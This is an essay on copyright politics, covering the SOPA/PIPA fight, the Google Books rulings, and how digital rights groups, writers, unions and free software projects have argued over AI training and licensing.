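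The Treatment Action Campaign, led by Zackie Achmat, intervened in the case with support from South Africa's main union federation. Médecins Sans Frontières and Oxfam campaigned abroad. In February 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a combination of AIDS drugs for $350 per patient per year, when patented versions cost $10,000 or more in rich countries. The companies dropped their lawsuit that April. In November, WTO members confirmed in the Doha Declaration that governments could authorise generic production of a medicine without the patent owner's consent.

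Indian companies later supplied most of the AIDS drugs that donors bought for poor countries. Indian law helped, because until 2005 it allowed patents on the process for making a medicine but not on the medicine itself. No copyright campaign of the period achieved anything as important. The AIDS drug campaigners won without abolishing patents, and they had a manufacturer ready to supply generic drugs.

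### What SOPA and PIPA would have done

In May 2011 Senator Patrick Leahy introduced the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA), and in October Representative Lamar Smith introduced the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA). Both bills targeted foreign websites that supplied Americans with pirated films and music or counterfeit goods. US courts had little power over the people who ran these sites, so the bills would have imposed duties on American companies that dealt with the sites.

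The Congressional Research Service's *Online Copyright Infringement and Counterfeiting* explains the procedure. The attorney general would ask a federal judge for an order against a foreign site and could then serve the order on four kinds of company:

- internet providers, which would have to stop the site's domain name from working for American customers
- search engines, which would have to remove links to it
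- payment companies, which would have to stop processing its American sales
- advertising networks, which would have to stop doing business with it

Copyright and trademark owners could also bring cases against both American and foreign sites, but a court order would let them cut off only payments and advertising. SOPA, as Smith introduced it, would have let them start without a judge by sending a notice to a payment company or advertising network, which would have had five days to cut the site off unless the site's owner objected. SOPA would also have allowed up to five years in prison for wilfully streaming copyrighted material for profit.

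Opponents were especially worried about SOPA's definition of a site "dedicated to theft of U.S. property", which included sites whose operators had deliberately avoided confirming that users were probably infringing copyright. Critics thought this would force services such as YouTube and Dropbox to monitor their users, which the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act had not required. Network engineers warned that blocking domain names would conflict with a new internet security system. The blocks would also be easy to evade, because people could still reach a site by its numerical address.

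Supporters replied that a site's owner would normally receive notice and a hearing before a judge issued an injunction, and that only the attorney general could have a site blocked. Maria Pallante, the head of the Copyright Office, told Congress that SOPA had "the right calibration" (*Statement of Maria A. Pallante*). The argument about judges was stronger for PIPA than for SOPA, because SOPA's five-day notices could be sent without first going to court.

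### The blackout of 18 January 2012

On 18 January Wikipedia replaced its English-language pages with a protest message for 24 hours. More than 2,000 of its contributors had taken part in the decision. Reddit also closed for the day, and Google linked to a petition from its home page. The organisers' preliminary figures, reported by New, were 115,000 participating websites, 10 million petition signatures and 3 million emails.

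Some of the other figures are less impressive than they look. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikipedia blackout affirms overwhelming support for free and open Internet* (2012) counted 162 million people who saw the protest page. Ars Technica's *SOPA protest by the numbers* (2012) described them in its headline as page views, which count a returning reader more than once. More than eight million American readers looked up their representatives, but nobody knows how many then contacted them. Two days later, the Wikimedia Foundation (2012) said millions of people had called Congress, but the organisers had counted 100,000 calls.

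Many members of Congress came out against the bills within a day. ProPublica's *SOPA Opera Update* listed 80 supporters and 31 opponents at the start of the day. By early the next morning, it listed 65 supporters and 101 opponents, with another 41 members leaning against. At least six co-sponsors withdrew, and no member announced new support.

These were public statements, not votes, and 332 members still had no clear position. ProPublica's staff also had to make some awkward choices, such as listing Senator Ben Cardin as a supporter because he was still a co-sponsor, although he had said he wouldn't vote for PIPA as written. On 20 January the Senate's leaders postponed a vote on PIPA and Smith postponed work on SOPA, and neither bill came back.

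The bills had already begun to weaken before the blackout. On 14 January the White House said it wouldn't support a law that reduced free expression or made the internet less secure, and both sponsors had offered to drop or delay domain blocking. Even so, the blackout's timing makes it the best explanation for the sudden shift in Congress.

### Technology companies and the coalition against the bills

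It is harder to say how much technology companies contributed to this victory. *Social Mobilization and the Networked Public Sphere* (Benkler, Roberts and colleagues, 2013) covers 9,757 online articles and posts about the bills and their predecessor from September 2010 to January 2012. It maps the links between the sites to show which ones other participants considered worth citing. Techdirt, a technology blog, attracted the most links, followed by the Electronic Frontier Foundation.

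A fairly small number of technology journalists, digital rights groups and bloggers kept the argument going for over a year. Swartz had co-founded one of these groups, Demand Progress, which gathered more than 300,000 signatures against the earlier bill. Large companies became prominent mainly from November 2011, when Google, Facebook, Twitter and others signed a joint letter to Congress. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, turned against SOPA that month. In December a Reddit user started a boycott of GoDaddy, which soon withdrew its support for the bill.

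Benkler and colleagues conclude that public debate online mattered more than lobbying. Their evidence shows that activists developed the case against the bills before the largest companies joined in. However, their method can't measure private meetings, emails or lobbying, and their conclusion fits Benkler's long-held view that the internet would make public debate more democratic. Activists made most of the arguments, but they needed Wikipedia, Google and Reddit to reach an audience they could not have reached alone. Fight for the Future, one of the main campaign groups, said that "tech companies and users teamed up."

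The coalition was also politically mixed. The left-leaning Demand Progress worked with Patrick Ruffini, a consultant who ran online campaigns for the right. Tea Party activists and the libertarian Cato Institute also opposed the bills. Civil libertarians feared censorship, while internet companies also had a financial interest in avoiding new legal duties. These groups could work together to stop a bill without agreeing on what copyright should be, and stopping a bill in Congress is much easier than passing one. Their victory did not change the longer copyright terms enacted in 1998.

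### Unions and artists who defended copyright

But the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, supported PIPA. Its president, Richard Trumka, welcomed the bill on the day Leahy introduced it, according to IATSE's *AFL-CIO Applauds Proposed Legislation Targeting Rogue Websites*. Entertainment unions and guilds representing more than 400,000 workers also supported it. In a statement published by the Directors Guild of America, they said "Online theft is stealing" and blamed it for thousands of lost jobs.

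Their members had a direct interest in copyright because many actors, directors and musicians receive further payments when companies resell or rebroadcast their work. These payments also help fund union pensions and health plans. In Next TV's *AFL-CIO*, union leaders rejected the idea that only "a few wealthy artists, creators and powerful corporations" cared about piracy. That is a fair point about who benefited, but it doesn't show that PIPA would have raised anyone's pay.

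Three days after the blackout, six unions and guilds, including the Teamsters and the Screen Actors Guild, defended the bills again in the Directors Guild of America's *Creative Community Joint Statement Regarding the PROTECT IP Act* (2012). They condemned "website attacks, blacklists, blackouts, and lies" and thanked the bills' sponsors, among them John Conyers, one of the most left-wing Democrats in the House.

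The left-wing press noticed the odd alliances over SOPA. In January 2012, Rupert Murdoch and the AFL-CIO both supported the bill, while Demand Progress and the Tea Party opposed it. The labour journalist Mike Elk reported in *Some Unions Support SOPA, But Would Anti-Piracy Bill Hurt or Help Workers?* that Murdoch had tweeted about the AFL-CIO's support.

Some left-wing artists also defended copyright when a technology company did the copying. The socialist songwriter Billy Bragg argued in 2008 that the founder of Bebo, a social network, should share the proceeds of its sale with the musicians whose songs had drawn people to the site. The novelist Ursula K. Le Guin resigned from the Authors Guild in 2009 because it had agreed to a settlement with Google over scanned books. She accused the guild of abandoning "the whole concept of copyright" to a corporation.

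### Google Books and the precedents for AI companies

Google began scanning books from major libraries in 2004, and the Authors Guild and several publishers sued the next year. Under the settlement that Le Guin disliked, Google would have paid $60 for each book it had scanned. It could then have sold access to the whole collection, with 63 per cent of the revenue going to copyright owners. Owners would have been included unless they opted out. A judge rejected the deal in 2011, partly because it would have given Google rights to the books of people who had never agreed.

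In 2015 an appeals court ruled that Google's scanning was fair use. Google had copied entire books, but it used them to let people search the text and see short extracts, which did not replace the books. The court had reached a similar decision the year before about HathiTrust, a digital library run by universities, which also gave blind readers access to full texts. The two rulings applied much the same rule to university libraries and to a commercial company.

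AI companies now rely on some of these decisions, while authors and publishers cite others. Samuelson's slides compare the cases. The main arguments are based on the courts' rulings.

| Dispute | What the court decided | Argument in AI lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| Photocopying by government librarians | Copying articles for researchers was fair use | AI companies: making many copies doesn't prove harm |
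| Taping television on Sony recorders | Recording a programme to watch later was fair use | AI companies: speculation about harm isn't enough |
| Photocopying by scientists at Texaco | A company had to pay because it could buy licences | Authors: a working market for licences counts against free copying |
| Napster and Grokster | Companies were liable for helping or encouraging users to infringe | Authors: a company can be responsible for what its users do |
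| Google Books and HathiTrust | Copying whole books to make them searchable was fair use | AI companies: copying works to analyse them has a different purpose from reading them |
| The Internet Archive's lending library | Lending complete scanned books was not fair use | Authors: a good purpose doesn't excuse a substitute for the original |

The reformers who supported the Google Books ruling were mostly thinking about search, scholarship and access for disabled readers. Judges can treat a university's copying more generously than a company's, but Samuelson notes that AI companies have no reason to ask for that distinction, and nearly all the US lawsuits are against large commercial developers. She warns that a broad ruling against these companies could also take away non-profit researchers' freedom to copy.

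## Positions on copyright before and after generative AI

Lawyers, writers and professional campaigners make up most of the people with dated statements on copyright from both before and after companies began selling generative AI. Some of these people are not on the left.

### Digital rights groups

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) represented StreamCast, one of the software companies in the Grokster case, and later supported Google's book scanning. In 2023 its lawyers likened training an image generator to building a search engine. EFF (2026) opposes Judge Chhabria's theory of "market dilution", under which large numbers of machine-written books could count as harm to authors even if none of the books copied a line. EFF objects that copyright law "punishes infringement, not competition", and that publishers could use the theory to claim whole genres and styles.

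EFF never campaigned to abolish copyright, and some abolitionists resent it for that. A writer for the libertarian site C4SIF (2025) calls EFF's staff "a bunch of hypocrites" for not opposing copyright itself.

Public Knowledge, a Washington group founded in 2001, has also kept its main position. In the Silicon Flatirons transcript, the law professor Blake Reid recalls that Hollywood's trade association once accused Public Knowledge's president, Gigi Sohn, and others of being apologists for online theft. In a February 2026 article, the group's lawyer Nick Garcia and Luke Hogg of the Foundation for American Innovation complained that the word "theft" lumps together how a company obtained a work, whether it may train on it, and whether its model then produces copies. They were open to some form of payment for creators but opposed mandates that would turn the internet "into a toll road".

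The group has softened towards some old opponents. Its lawyer Meredith Rose spent years fighting publishers who wanted payment for links to their news stories. She still thinks charging for links was a bad idea, but she told the Silicon Flatirons conference that she now has long conversations with the same people because she accepts that local journalism may be in real danger.

Pamela Samuelson and three Berkeley colleagues founded Authors Alliance in 2014 for writers who mainly want to reach readers. It supported Google's book scanning that year, and in 2023 it told the US Copyright Office that training AI models is generally fair use. In August 2025 it joined EFF, Public Knowledge and two library associations in asking an appeals court to review the class action against Anthropic.

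Creative Commons has changed its position more than the other three. In 2019 journalists reported that IBM had used nearly a million photographs with Creative Commons licences in facial recognition research. Ryan Merkley, who then ran the organisation, replied that copyright was a poor tool for protecting privacy or regulating AI research. In 2023 Creative Commons argued that training could be fair use. In June 2025 it proposed "CC signals", machine-readable requests that the publisher of a collection could attach to it. A publisher using any signal would ask AI developers for credit, and could also ask them to support the collection, support shared resources more widely, or use the material only in open AI systems.

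CC signals are not licences, and Creative Commons said it didn't want to create a new property right. A developer could generally ignore the signals where the law allows training without permission. In December 2025 Creative Commons also cautiously supported "pay-to-crawl" systems, which charge automated programs for access to websites. Creative Commons was set up to spare people from asking permission. It now helps publishers ask for something in return, though it still doesn't say that they own what a model learns.

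### Writers, lawyers and parties

Cory Doctorow put his first novel online under a Creative Commons licence in 2003. In *Chokepoint Capitalism*, published two months before ChatGPT's release, he and the law professor Rebecca Giblin argued that a few large companies capture most of what creators earn. Doctorow compares giving artists more copyright to giving a bullied child more lunch money, which the bullies take. He has made the same argument about AI training since early 2023, while remaining one of the AI industry's harshest critics.

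The journalist Sarah Jeong comes closer to changing her mind. In *The Internet of Garbage* (2015), she warned against relying on copyright law to deal with online harassment. At the 2025 Silicon Flatirons conference, she accused AI companies of a "wholesale destruction of human knowledge and culture". She thinks they went ahead partly because they expected the Google Books ruling and similar decisions to protect them. In her view, those decisions were good because they helped human readers, and AI companies are now burying the same readers in junk.

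But Jeong didn't ask for stronger copyright. She agreed with Samuelson that copyright isn't a jobs programme, and said that AI would make people less skilled and less literate even under "full communism", with every artist housed and fed. When asked how the law should define progress, she declined to recommend a policy. Annemarie Bridy, a copyright lawyer at Google, disputed Jeong's account of the history and said that no developer had been certain fair use would protect it.

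Matthew Butterick, a typographer and lawyer, is helping to sue several AI companies. He sold fonts and never campaigned against copyright, so he is not a convert to it, though he may look like one because he had earlier released his own publishing software as free software. In a 2023 essay, he writes that arguments for copyright reform "have merit". He says he objects to companies that break the law, and that they are welcome to compete with artists legally. This position is consistent with his past, but it assumes that the companies broke the law, which is the question in dispute in the lawsuits.

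Felix Reda, the Pirate parties' best-known copyright specialist, represented the German Pirates in the European Parliament from 2014 to 2019. In a 2015 report, Reda called for a right to analyse texts and data by computer for any purpose. After GitHub introduced Copilot, which writes code, Reda argued in a July 2021 essay that it did not infringe programmers' copyright and that tighter copyright would not help free software. Reda had left the party by then and later took a job at GitHub, so the essay is not evidence of what the party's voters thought.

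The clearest change is in the Green Party of England and Wales, which is well to the left of Labour on economics. In its 2015 manifesto, the party promised to make copyright shorter and more flexible and to prevent patents on software. Novelists protested when they found a party policy document suggesting a usual limit of fourteen years. In the AI section of their 2024 manifesto, the Greens insisted on protecting the intellectual property of artists, writers and musicians. They had plainly moved from limiting copyright to defending it, although a party can want copyright to be short and still want it enforced while it lasts.

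| Person or organisation | Before generative AI | Since | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFF | Defended file-sharing software and book scanning | Defends training as fair use | Kept |
| Public Knowledge | Defended fair use and opposed SOPA | Opposes licensing mandates but is open to helping news publishers | Kept, with a softer tone |
| Authors Alliance | Supported Google's book scanning | Defends training as fair use | Kept |
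| Creative Commons | Called copyright a poor tool for regulating AI | Proposes requests for credit and support | Qualified |
| Doctorow | Said large companies capture creators' earnings | Says the same about training | Kept |
| Jeong | Warned against using copyright to fight harassment | Blames AI companies' reliance on fair use for grave cultural damage | Qualified |
| Butterick | Sold fonts and released free software | Sues AI companies but sees merit in reform | No reversal |
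| Reda, formerly of the German Pirates | Wanted a broad right to analyse data | Defended Copilot in 2021 | Kept |
| Green Party of England and Wales | Wanted shorter copyright | Wants creators' intellectual property protected | Changed emphasis |

This sample is small and over-represents copyright specialists. They have their own published arguments to defend, so they are probably less likely to change their minds than people who once shared a slogan about piracy.

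### Changed minds and changed membership

A movement's position can change as people join and leave, even if no one changes their mind. The media scholar Aram Sinnreich, an expert witness in the Grokster case, described something like this at the Silicon Flatirons conference. Around 2008 to 2010, Lessig's ideas inspired a free culture movement among undergraduates, and students at New York University asked Sinnreich to advise their group. He thinks the movement died out because streaming made music and films cheap, legal and easy to find. His current students understand the old arguments but aren't morally invested in them.

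Xiyin Tang, a law professor who also grew up with Napster, told the conference that her students now tend to see themselves as owners. They have never received a threatening letter from a record company, and many people their age hope to earn money from what they post online. Someone who is 20 in 2026 and calls AI training theft was a toddler when Sinnreich's students were reading Lessig. Both professors are describing their own classrooms, so this is weak evidence about young people in general, but it is consistent with the record of organisations that mostly kept their positions while attitudes around them changed.

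Sinnreich himself still thinks that AI training is fair use, and he says he hasn't claimed the money he may be owed for his own books under Anthropic's settlement. His literary agent argued with him about it for an hour.

Many creators may have had no earlier position to abandon. The Canadian law professor Carys Craig gives an example in *The AI-Copyright Trap* (2025). In 2019 a parliamentary committee recommended that Canada let people copy works for "informational analysis", which would have covered AI training. Very few witnesses objected, and only one, a publisher, argued for collective licences instead. When the government consulted on the subject in 2021, the creative industries opposed such an exception because it would deny them payment. This was before ChatGPT, and these industries had always defended copyright.

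Some of the sharpest reversals have come from businesses. Ben Sheffner, a lawyer for Hollywood's trade association, recalled that he used to be the odd man out at conferences of media lawyers, because news organisations relied on fair use in their reporting and strongly defended it. At least half a dozen news organisations have since sued AI companies.

Fan fiction writers are a harder case for the view that only the membership changed. They borrow other people's characters and depend on fair use more than almost anyone. Yet when the scholar Mel Stanfill surveyed about 2,600 fan creators, 85 per cent felt somewhat or extremely negative about generative AI. Casey Fiesler, who reported the result to the conference, had studied the same communities a decade earlier and found strong rules against making money from copying and against copying without credit. AI companies break both rules, so these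 fans may well be applying an old standard to them, although the survey measured fans' views of AI only once and can't show what they thought before.

Published statements are even weaker evidence of what ordinary supporters think. A donor who stopped giving to EFF because of AI, or a former Pirate voter who now wants illustrators to be paid, has probably left no record. Supporters also join organisations for different reasons, and someone who gave money to EFF to oppose government surveillance may never have read its views on copyright.

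In the LWN thread, anton asked for an example of one person with both views. A reader called Karellen had already come close, writing in reply to cypherpunks2 that copyright should be abolished, but that until then "megacorps should be held to the same standard as regular people". *Intellectual Property Won't Stop AI* is another near match, since it supports using copyright law against AI without endorsing copyright itself. Neither calls copying theft. These two examples show that people can combine the two positions, but not how common the combination is.

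### Whether one person can hold both views

A law requiring everyone who trains a model to obtain a licence for each copyrighted work in the training data would apply to OpenAI. It would also apply to the graduate students at Berkeley who, according to Samuelson, train their own models as part of their education, and to volunteers making a small model for anyone to download.

Dilinger defended the anti-capitalists on LWN by arguing that copying by the weak is different from the powerful copying from them. This principle is coherent, but it is a reason to oppose the imaginary law as written, because the law would apply to the student as well as OpenAI. Someone who holds this view should want an exemption for people without much power. European law already has a partial one. Under the 2019 copyright directive, universities and libraries may copy works they can lawfully read in order to analyse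 them for research, and copyright owners can't forbid it. Others may copy works for analysis unless the owner has opted out. The Berkeley students would probably be safe under such a rule, but the volunteers would have to respect the same opt-outs as OpenAI.

Karellen's argument about equal treatment fits the imaginary law better, because that law would apply to everyone. Many people find it galling that Aaron Swartz faced decades in prison when AI companies have copied far more and faced only civil lawsuits. The authorities could treat people equally either by punishing the companies or by leaving everyone alone, so two people who want equal treatment could support opposite sides in the same lawsuit. A reader called pizza, for example, hoped Meta would win its case over pirated books, because anybody could then say they were pirating a book to train a "personal AI".

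Other opponents say they are defending labour rather than property. Fiesler has some early evidence that people think this way. When she asked people about AI training on material they post online, such as photographs and blog posts, they were more likely to describe the material as labour or research data than as property. But a licence fee goes to whoever owns the copyright. If a magazine owns an illustration, the fee under the hypothetical law would go to the magazine, and the illustrator would get a share only if a contract required it. Someone who cares about labour would therefore need to know what these contracts say before judging the law.

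Someone who says both that copying is never theft and that AI companies are thieves because they copy is still contradicting themselves. Cypherpunks2 made this point in reply to dilinger, granting that the anti-capitalists had a consistent worldview but not a consistent argument. The anti-capitalists could fix the argument by saying "exploitation" instead of "theft", though the slogan would lose its appeal to people who believe in property.

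Opponents who use copyright against AI companies also face a practical conflict, because they often have to ask judges to narrow fair use, which protects archives, fan writers and people who repair their own machines. EFF similarly warned, in a post collected in *Tori Noble's Techdirt Profile*, that technical standards letting websites turn away automated programs would also block archivists, researchers and accessibility tools for disabled people. Rose said that some news publishers accept such damage because they won't survive long enough to see it unless they use copyright now.

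### The copyright trap

Craig calls it a trap to believe that copyright is the best way to protect human creators from AI. She thinks stronger copyright would please a few powerful companies, hurt many of the artists who ask for it, and be almost impossible to undo. History supports the last claim, since Congress has repeatedly extended copyright terms and has never reversed an extension.

She describes three mistakes that lead people into it. The first is to assume that if a work has value to somebody, somebody must own that value. An AI company may profit from the patterns in a million paintings, but people have always profited from studying other people's art without owing the artists anything. The second is to treat every unauthorised copy as a wrong in itself, even though computers make copies whenever they process anything. The third is to believe that stronger rights will support starving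 artists. Whether they do depends on who ends up holding those rights.

Craig also thinks that training doesn't infringe copyright. In her view, a book communicates something to a reader, but a machine isn't a reader and turns the text into statistics about words. She would not grant copyright in the machine's output. In 2021, she and other Canadian scholars had already argued for freedom to train, so she too has kept her position. Her account works best for a model that learns general patterns. It is less convincing when a model can reproduce a newspaper article almost word for word, because the output then contains the article's expression.

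Doctorow objects that if the law gave writers a new right to charge for training, publishers could demand that right as a condition of publication, and most writers couldn't refuse. In June 2024 the technology writer Molly White posted a passage that makes the same case. It describes the companies suing over training as "union-busters and wage-stealers", and argues that promising workers more copyright treats them as if they were small businesses negotiating with other businesses.

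An older dispute supports his argument. In 2001 freelance journalists led by Jonathan Tasini, the president of the National Writers Union, won a Supreme Court case against the *New York Times*, which had put their articles into electronic databases without permission. After the ruling, the *Times* removed articles by writers who wouldn't release their claims. It could still get round the ruling for new work, because it had already begun to require freelancers to sign over their electronic rights.

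In 2024 HarperCollins asked authors for their consent before it licensed their books for AI training and offered them $2,500 a title. The academic publisher Taylor & Francis, which expected £58 million from AI deals that year, did not ask its authors first, and many complained. The difference suggests that the terms of existing contracts matter at least as much as the law on training.

### Licences, monopoly and the authors' reply

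Carrier and Slater (2025) argue in *Worried About AI Monopoly?* that a licence requirement would strengthen the technology companies it was meant to restrain. Google and Meta can already train on what people post to YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, because users agree to this in the terms of service. A start-up has no such posts to use and would have to trace the owners of old web pages, newspaper comments and out-of-print books, for whom no complete register exists. Even a ban on pirated books would help Google, which has spent hundreds of millions of dollars scanning 40 million books, while each new competitor would have to scan its own. Slater used to work on policy at Google, but the rule he defends here would reduce one of the company's advantages.

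They also doubt that artists would earn much. Stability AI was worth about $1 billion when its image generator became famous, and it had trained the generator on more than 2 billion images. If the company had given artists its entire value, they would have received a one-time payment of about 50 cents per image.

That sum is a poor guide to what other creators could earn. Stability AI was a small company that trained on a huge number of images. By October 2025 investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion, and companies train on far fewer books than images. Carrier and Slater themselves expect authors to receive about $1,500 for each book in Anthropic's settlement, though this is compensation for piracy, not a fee for training.

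The Authors Guild (2025) told the White House that AI companies should license books. The guild represents more than 17,000 American writers and had sued Google over book scanning twenty years earlier, so it hasn't changed sides either. Its main argument is that AI companies pay for electricity, data centres and programmers, and should also pay for books, which are just as essential to their products. It cites dozens of licensing deals as proof that licences are practical, and says they cost a tiny amount compared with data centres. It also argues that AI is more dangerous to writers than earlier technologies were, because a model trained on their books can produce competing ones.

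The guild reports that full-time writers earn a median of $20,000 a year from all their writing, 42 per cent less than a decade before. The survey covered income in 2022, so generative AI can't have caused the fall. But such low incomes explain why writers resent subsidising some of the richest companies in the world.

The guild and its critics mostly have different buyers in mind when they discuss cost. A fee that is trivial for a company with its own data centres could stop a university laboratory or a volunteer project. The guild also doesn't ask for a licence for everything, since it says that much of what people post on the open web, such as comments and social media posts, was never meant to earn money and would not lose value through training. This exception makes the proposal more workable, but the proposal would do nothing for the fan writers in Stanfill's survey, many of whom never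 wanted money.

### Accelerationism and the charge of serving big companies

Benjamin Sobel, a legal scholar, agrees with the old reformers that copyright is too strict but thinks they are making a tactical mistake. They hope a victory for AI companies will expand fair use for everyone, but Sobel expects judges to let machines learn from books for free while people still have to pay. In *Copyright Accelerationism*, an essay quoted in a review in the online legal journal Jotwell, he writes that someone who downloaded a pirated Beatles album and said she only wanted to learn to write songs like Lennon and McCartney would "be laughed out of court."

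Sobel therefore wants campaigners to demand that judges apply existing law to AI companies with full severity, so that the companies need copyright reform badly enough to lobby for it. Sobel also wants campaigners to refuse any exemption that covers only AI. Butterick complained that reformers have never explained where the votes for a weaker law would come from. Sobel in effect answers that the AI industry's investors could supply them.

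The plan depends on the companies having no easier option, but they have at least two. They could lobby for their own exemption, or buy licences from the largest copyright owners and leave the law as it is. The law professor Matthew Sag noted in December 2025 that OpenAI and Disney had announced a partnership. Each deal of this kind reduces the companies' need for reform. Christopher Buccafusco, who reviewed the essay for Jotwell, admires it but concedes that Sobel says little about how the pressure would lead to better law.

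Sobel thinks the reformers are helping AI companies by accident. Paris Marx, who writes the newsletter Disconnect, is much less forgiving. In 2024, Marx noticed that anti-copyright activists were making the same argument as the Chamber of Progress, a lobby group for Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and others, which had launched a campaign to keep training on copyrighted works legal. Marx says the activists "flipped" because of their libertarian politics.

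Two years later, EFF and the lobby group Chamber of Progress filed a joint brief, *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026), supporting the defendants in a lawsuit over the training of language models. EFF's lawyers represented both organisations. So Marx was right that they are allies on this issue.

EFF's legal argument is much the same as when it defended a file-sharing company in 2005 and sided with Google against SOPA in 2012, which counts against the claim that it "flipped". But its corporate allies are now far richer and more widely disliked, and its opponents include struggling illustrators as well as film studios. EFF has also opposed the same companies on other issues, for instance by supporting Epic Games in its competition case against Apple. A more damaging criticism would be that EFF kept applying an old principle after the principle's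 effects had changed. EFF admits that AI may harm some people and says that copyright is the wrong remedy, but it puts much more effort into defeating that remedy than into finding another.

Electronic Frontiers Australia has different priorities from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a separate organisation with a similar name. On the Australian group's website, Doczi argues that copyright protects too little. She points out that anyone can ask an image generator for "Aboriginal art" and pass off the result as authentic. Copyright protects individual authors and markets, so it offers little to a community whose style belongs to no single artist. She wants rules that restrain AI companies before the harm happens.

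### Labour rights instead of copyright

Tang argues in *Intellectual Property Law as Labor Policy* (2025) that copyright has always governed creative labor as well as the works it produces, although scholars rarely discuss it that way. Two rules in US law divide money and power between workers and companies. The employer normally counts as the author of a script that an employee writes as part of the job, and authors who sold their rights can sometimes reclaim them decades later.

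Tang therefore asks what a rule does to the people who make the work, rather than whether there should be more or less copyright. One of her examples is a 2022 decision in which a judge stopped Penguin Random House from buying the rival publisher Simon & Schuster, because authors would have had fewer bidders for their books. The decision hardly concerned the readers who buy books. Another example is the rule that purely machine-made work gets no copyright. Tang would defend that rule because it gives studios a reason to keep hiring writers, whereas most of its defenders say that only humans can be truly creative. She told the Silicon Flatirons conference that this incentive had strengthened screenwriters' position during their 2023 strike.

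Her approach can support limits on copyright in one case and payments to copyright owners in another. Carrier and Slater quote her warning that more expensive licences would enrich the companies that already dominate the media. At the conference, though, she favoured something like a compulsory licence for AI training, which would let developers use any work at a fixed rate without the owner's permission. These positions are compatible, because a fixed rate would stop large publishers from making exclusive deals that shut out small developers. Universities could pay a lower rate or nothing. The money would still go to copyright owners unless the law reserved a share for the people who did the work.

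Labour rights also leave out many artists. The screenwriters could strike because they were employees with a union, but Butterick points out that most artists are independent contractors, with no minimum wage or employer health insurance. US labour law doesn't protect their right to bargain as a group, and they risk breaking competition law if they agree on prices among themselves. Copyright may be a freelance illustrator's only legal claim, which helps to explain why so many have used it regardless of what they think of companies like Disney.

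The Authors Guild has asked Congress to change competition law so that creators can negotiate with AI companies together. Doctorow disagrees with the guild about AI training, but he also wants creative workers to be able to bargain with a whole industry at once, as screenwriters do.

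## How free software projects have responded to AI

Free software programmers had given everyone permission to copy and change their source code before AI companies wanted to train on it. Many kept their code on GitHub, the largest code-sharing website, which Microsoft owns. In 2021 GitHub and OpenAI introduced Copilot, a coding assistant they had trained on the site's public projects. Programmers therefore began arguing about training data at least a year before most illustrators and novelists did.

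### Why existing licences do little about training

Free licences permit any use, including training a model. Copyleft's conditions apply only when someone distributes the program or a work based on it, or, under the AGPL, runs a modified version for the public. A company that trains a model on copyleft code and sells access to the model has done neither, unless the model or its output counts as a work based on that code.

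Sometimes the output looks like a copy. In October 2022 Tim Davis, a professor at Texas A&M University, showed Copilot reproducing his copyleft code for sparse matrices line by line, down to the comments. In *Software Freedom as Civic Care*, Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, pointed out that the output carried neither Davis's name nor his licence. Most output doesn't match an existing program so closely, and a company can argue that its model has learned only statistical patterns.

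European courts have disagreed about whether a trained model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In November 2025 the High Court in London ruled that an image generator's weights were not a copy of the pictures used to train it. A week later a Munich court ruled that a model that could reproduce song lyrics did contain copies of them.

Some programmers think existing licences are good enough. flammie, a computational linguist who uses copyleft for texts and software, argues that when a model generates this work, the output must already credit the author and carry the same licence. Arne Babenhauserheide, in his reply to wingolog, wanted the AGPL to cover anything even slightly related to his code that a model writes after training on it. But declaring that a licence covers a model's output doesn't make it so. In Debian's *GR -- Allow AI-Assisted Contributions* (2026) thread, Jonathan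 Dowland imagined a model trained only on compatible free software, with the GPL applied to the weights and every output. Another participant doubted that Debian had the standing to decide that all outputs are legally derivative.

AI can also help people avoid copyleft by rewriting a program. SourceHut (2026), a code-hosting company, gives the example of chardet, a library that detects how a text file is encoded. Its maintainer had an AI model rewrite it and released the new version under a permissive licence instead of its copyleft one. If the rewrite copies none of the original's expression, copyright doesn't restrict it. In *Is it free software?*, a discussion on LWN, farnz (2026) applies the same reasoning to OpenWRT, a free router operating system that grew out of code a manufacturer had to release under the GPL. With today's tools, a manufacturer could have a model write the whole system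 and not have to release the source code. farnz expects this to hurt small copyright holders most, because copying will become harder to prove.

### The Copilot lawsuit

In November 2022 a group of anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI, with Matthew Butterick among their lawyers. They did not accuse the companies of ordinary copyright infringement, so the case can't settle whether training is fair use. The trial judge dismissed several claims in May 2023, including fraud and interference with contracts, according to Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub*. After another round of dismissals, the programmers had two claims for breach of contract and one under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which they took to an appeals court.

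The DMCA forbids deliberately removing an author's name, copyright notice or licence terms from a work. The programmers said Copilot did this whenever it reproduced their code without the notices. Writing for the appeals court in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* on 16 September 2026, Miller (2026) accepted that the programmers faced a substantial risk of injury but rejected the claim. In his view, Copilot creates new code that never had a notice, rather than removing one from an existing copy.

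The programmers also argued that the companies had violated the law earlier, when they fed the code into the models. The judges refused to consider this argument because the programmers hadn't given the court enough notice of it, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*. Other plaintiffs could still raise it. The ruling left the contract claims undecided. These matter more to the free software movement because they concern whether companies must obey the conditions of open source licences.

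The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Public Knowledge had filed a joint brief in the case. The decision went against programmers, but Mullin (2026), writing for the foundation in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, welcomed it as a big win for "internet users and programmers".

### Withdrawing code or freeing the models

In January 2026 the blog post *On FLOSS and training LLMs* urged developers of free/libre and open source software (FLOSS) to block AI companies' crawlers, the programs that download web pages in bulk. It also called on them to leave GitHub and similar sites and to make people who use "anti-ethical tools" unwelcome in their communities.

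The programmer Hong Minhee replied with a Marxist case for the opposite strategy in *Histomat of F/OSS* ("histomat" is short for historical materialism). Hong agreed that the companies had behaved badly and that existing licences probably couldn't stop them, but was happy for models to learn from free code as long as the models were free too. Hong saw the injustice as the enclosure of programmers' shared work.

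Hong opposed withdrawing, arguing that it would mainly deprive more open projects of good code because OpenAI and Anthropic had already collected what they needed. Hong also argued that shunning people would split the movement over questions such as whether someone may use ChatGPT to find a bug. Free software had succeeded by attaching conditions to access, and Hong didn't want to deny access instead.

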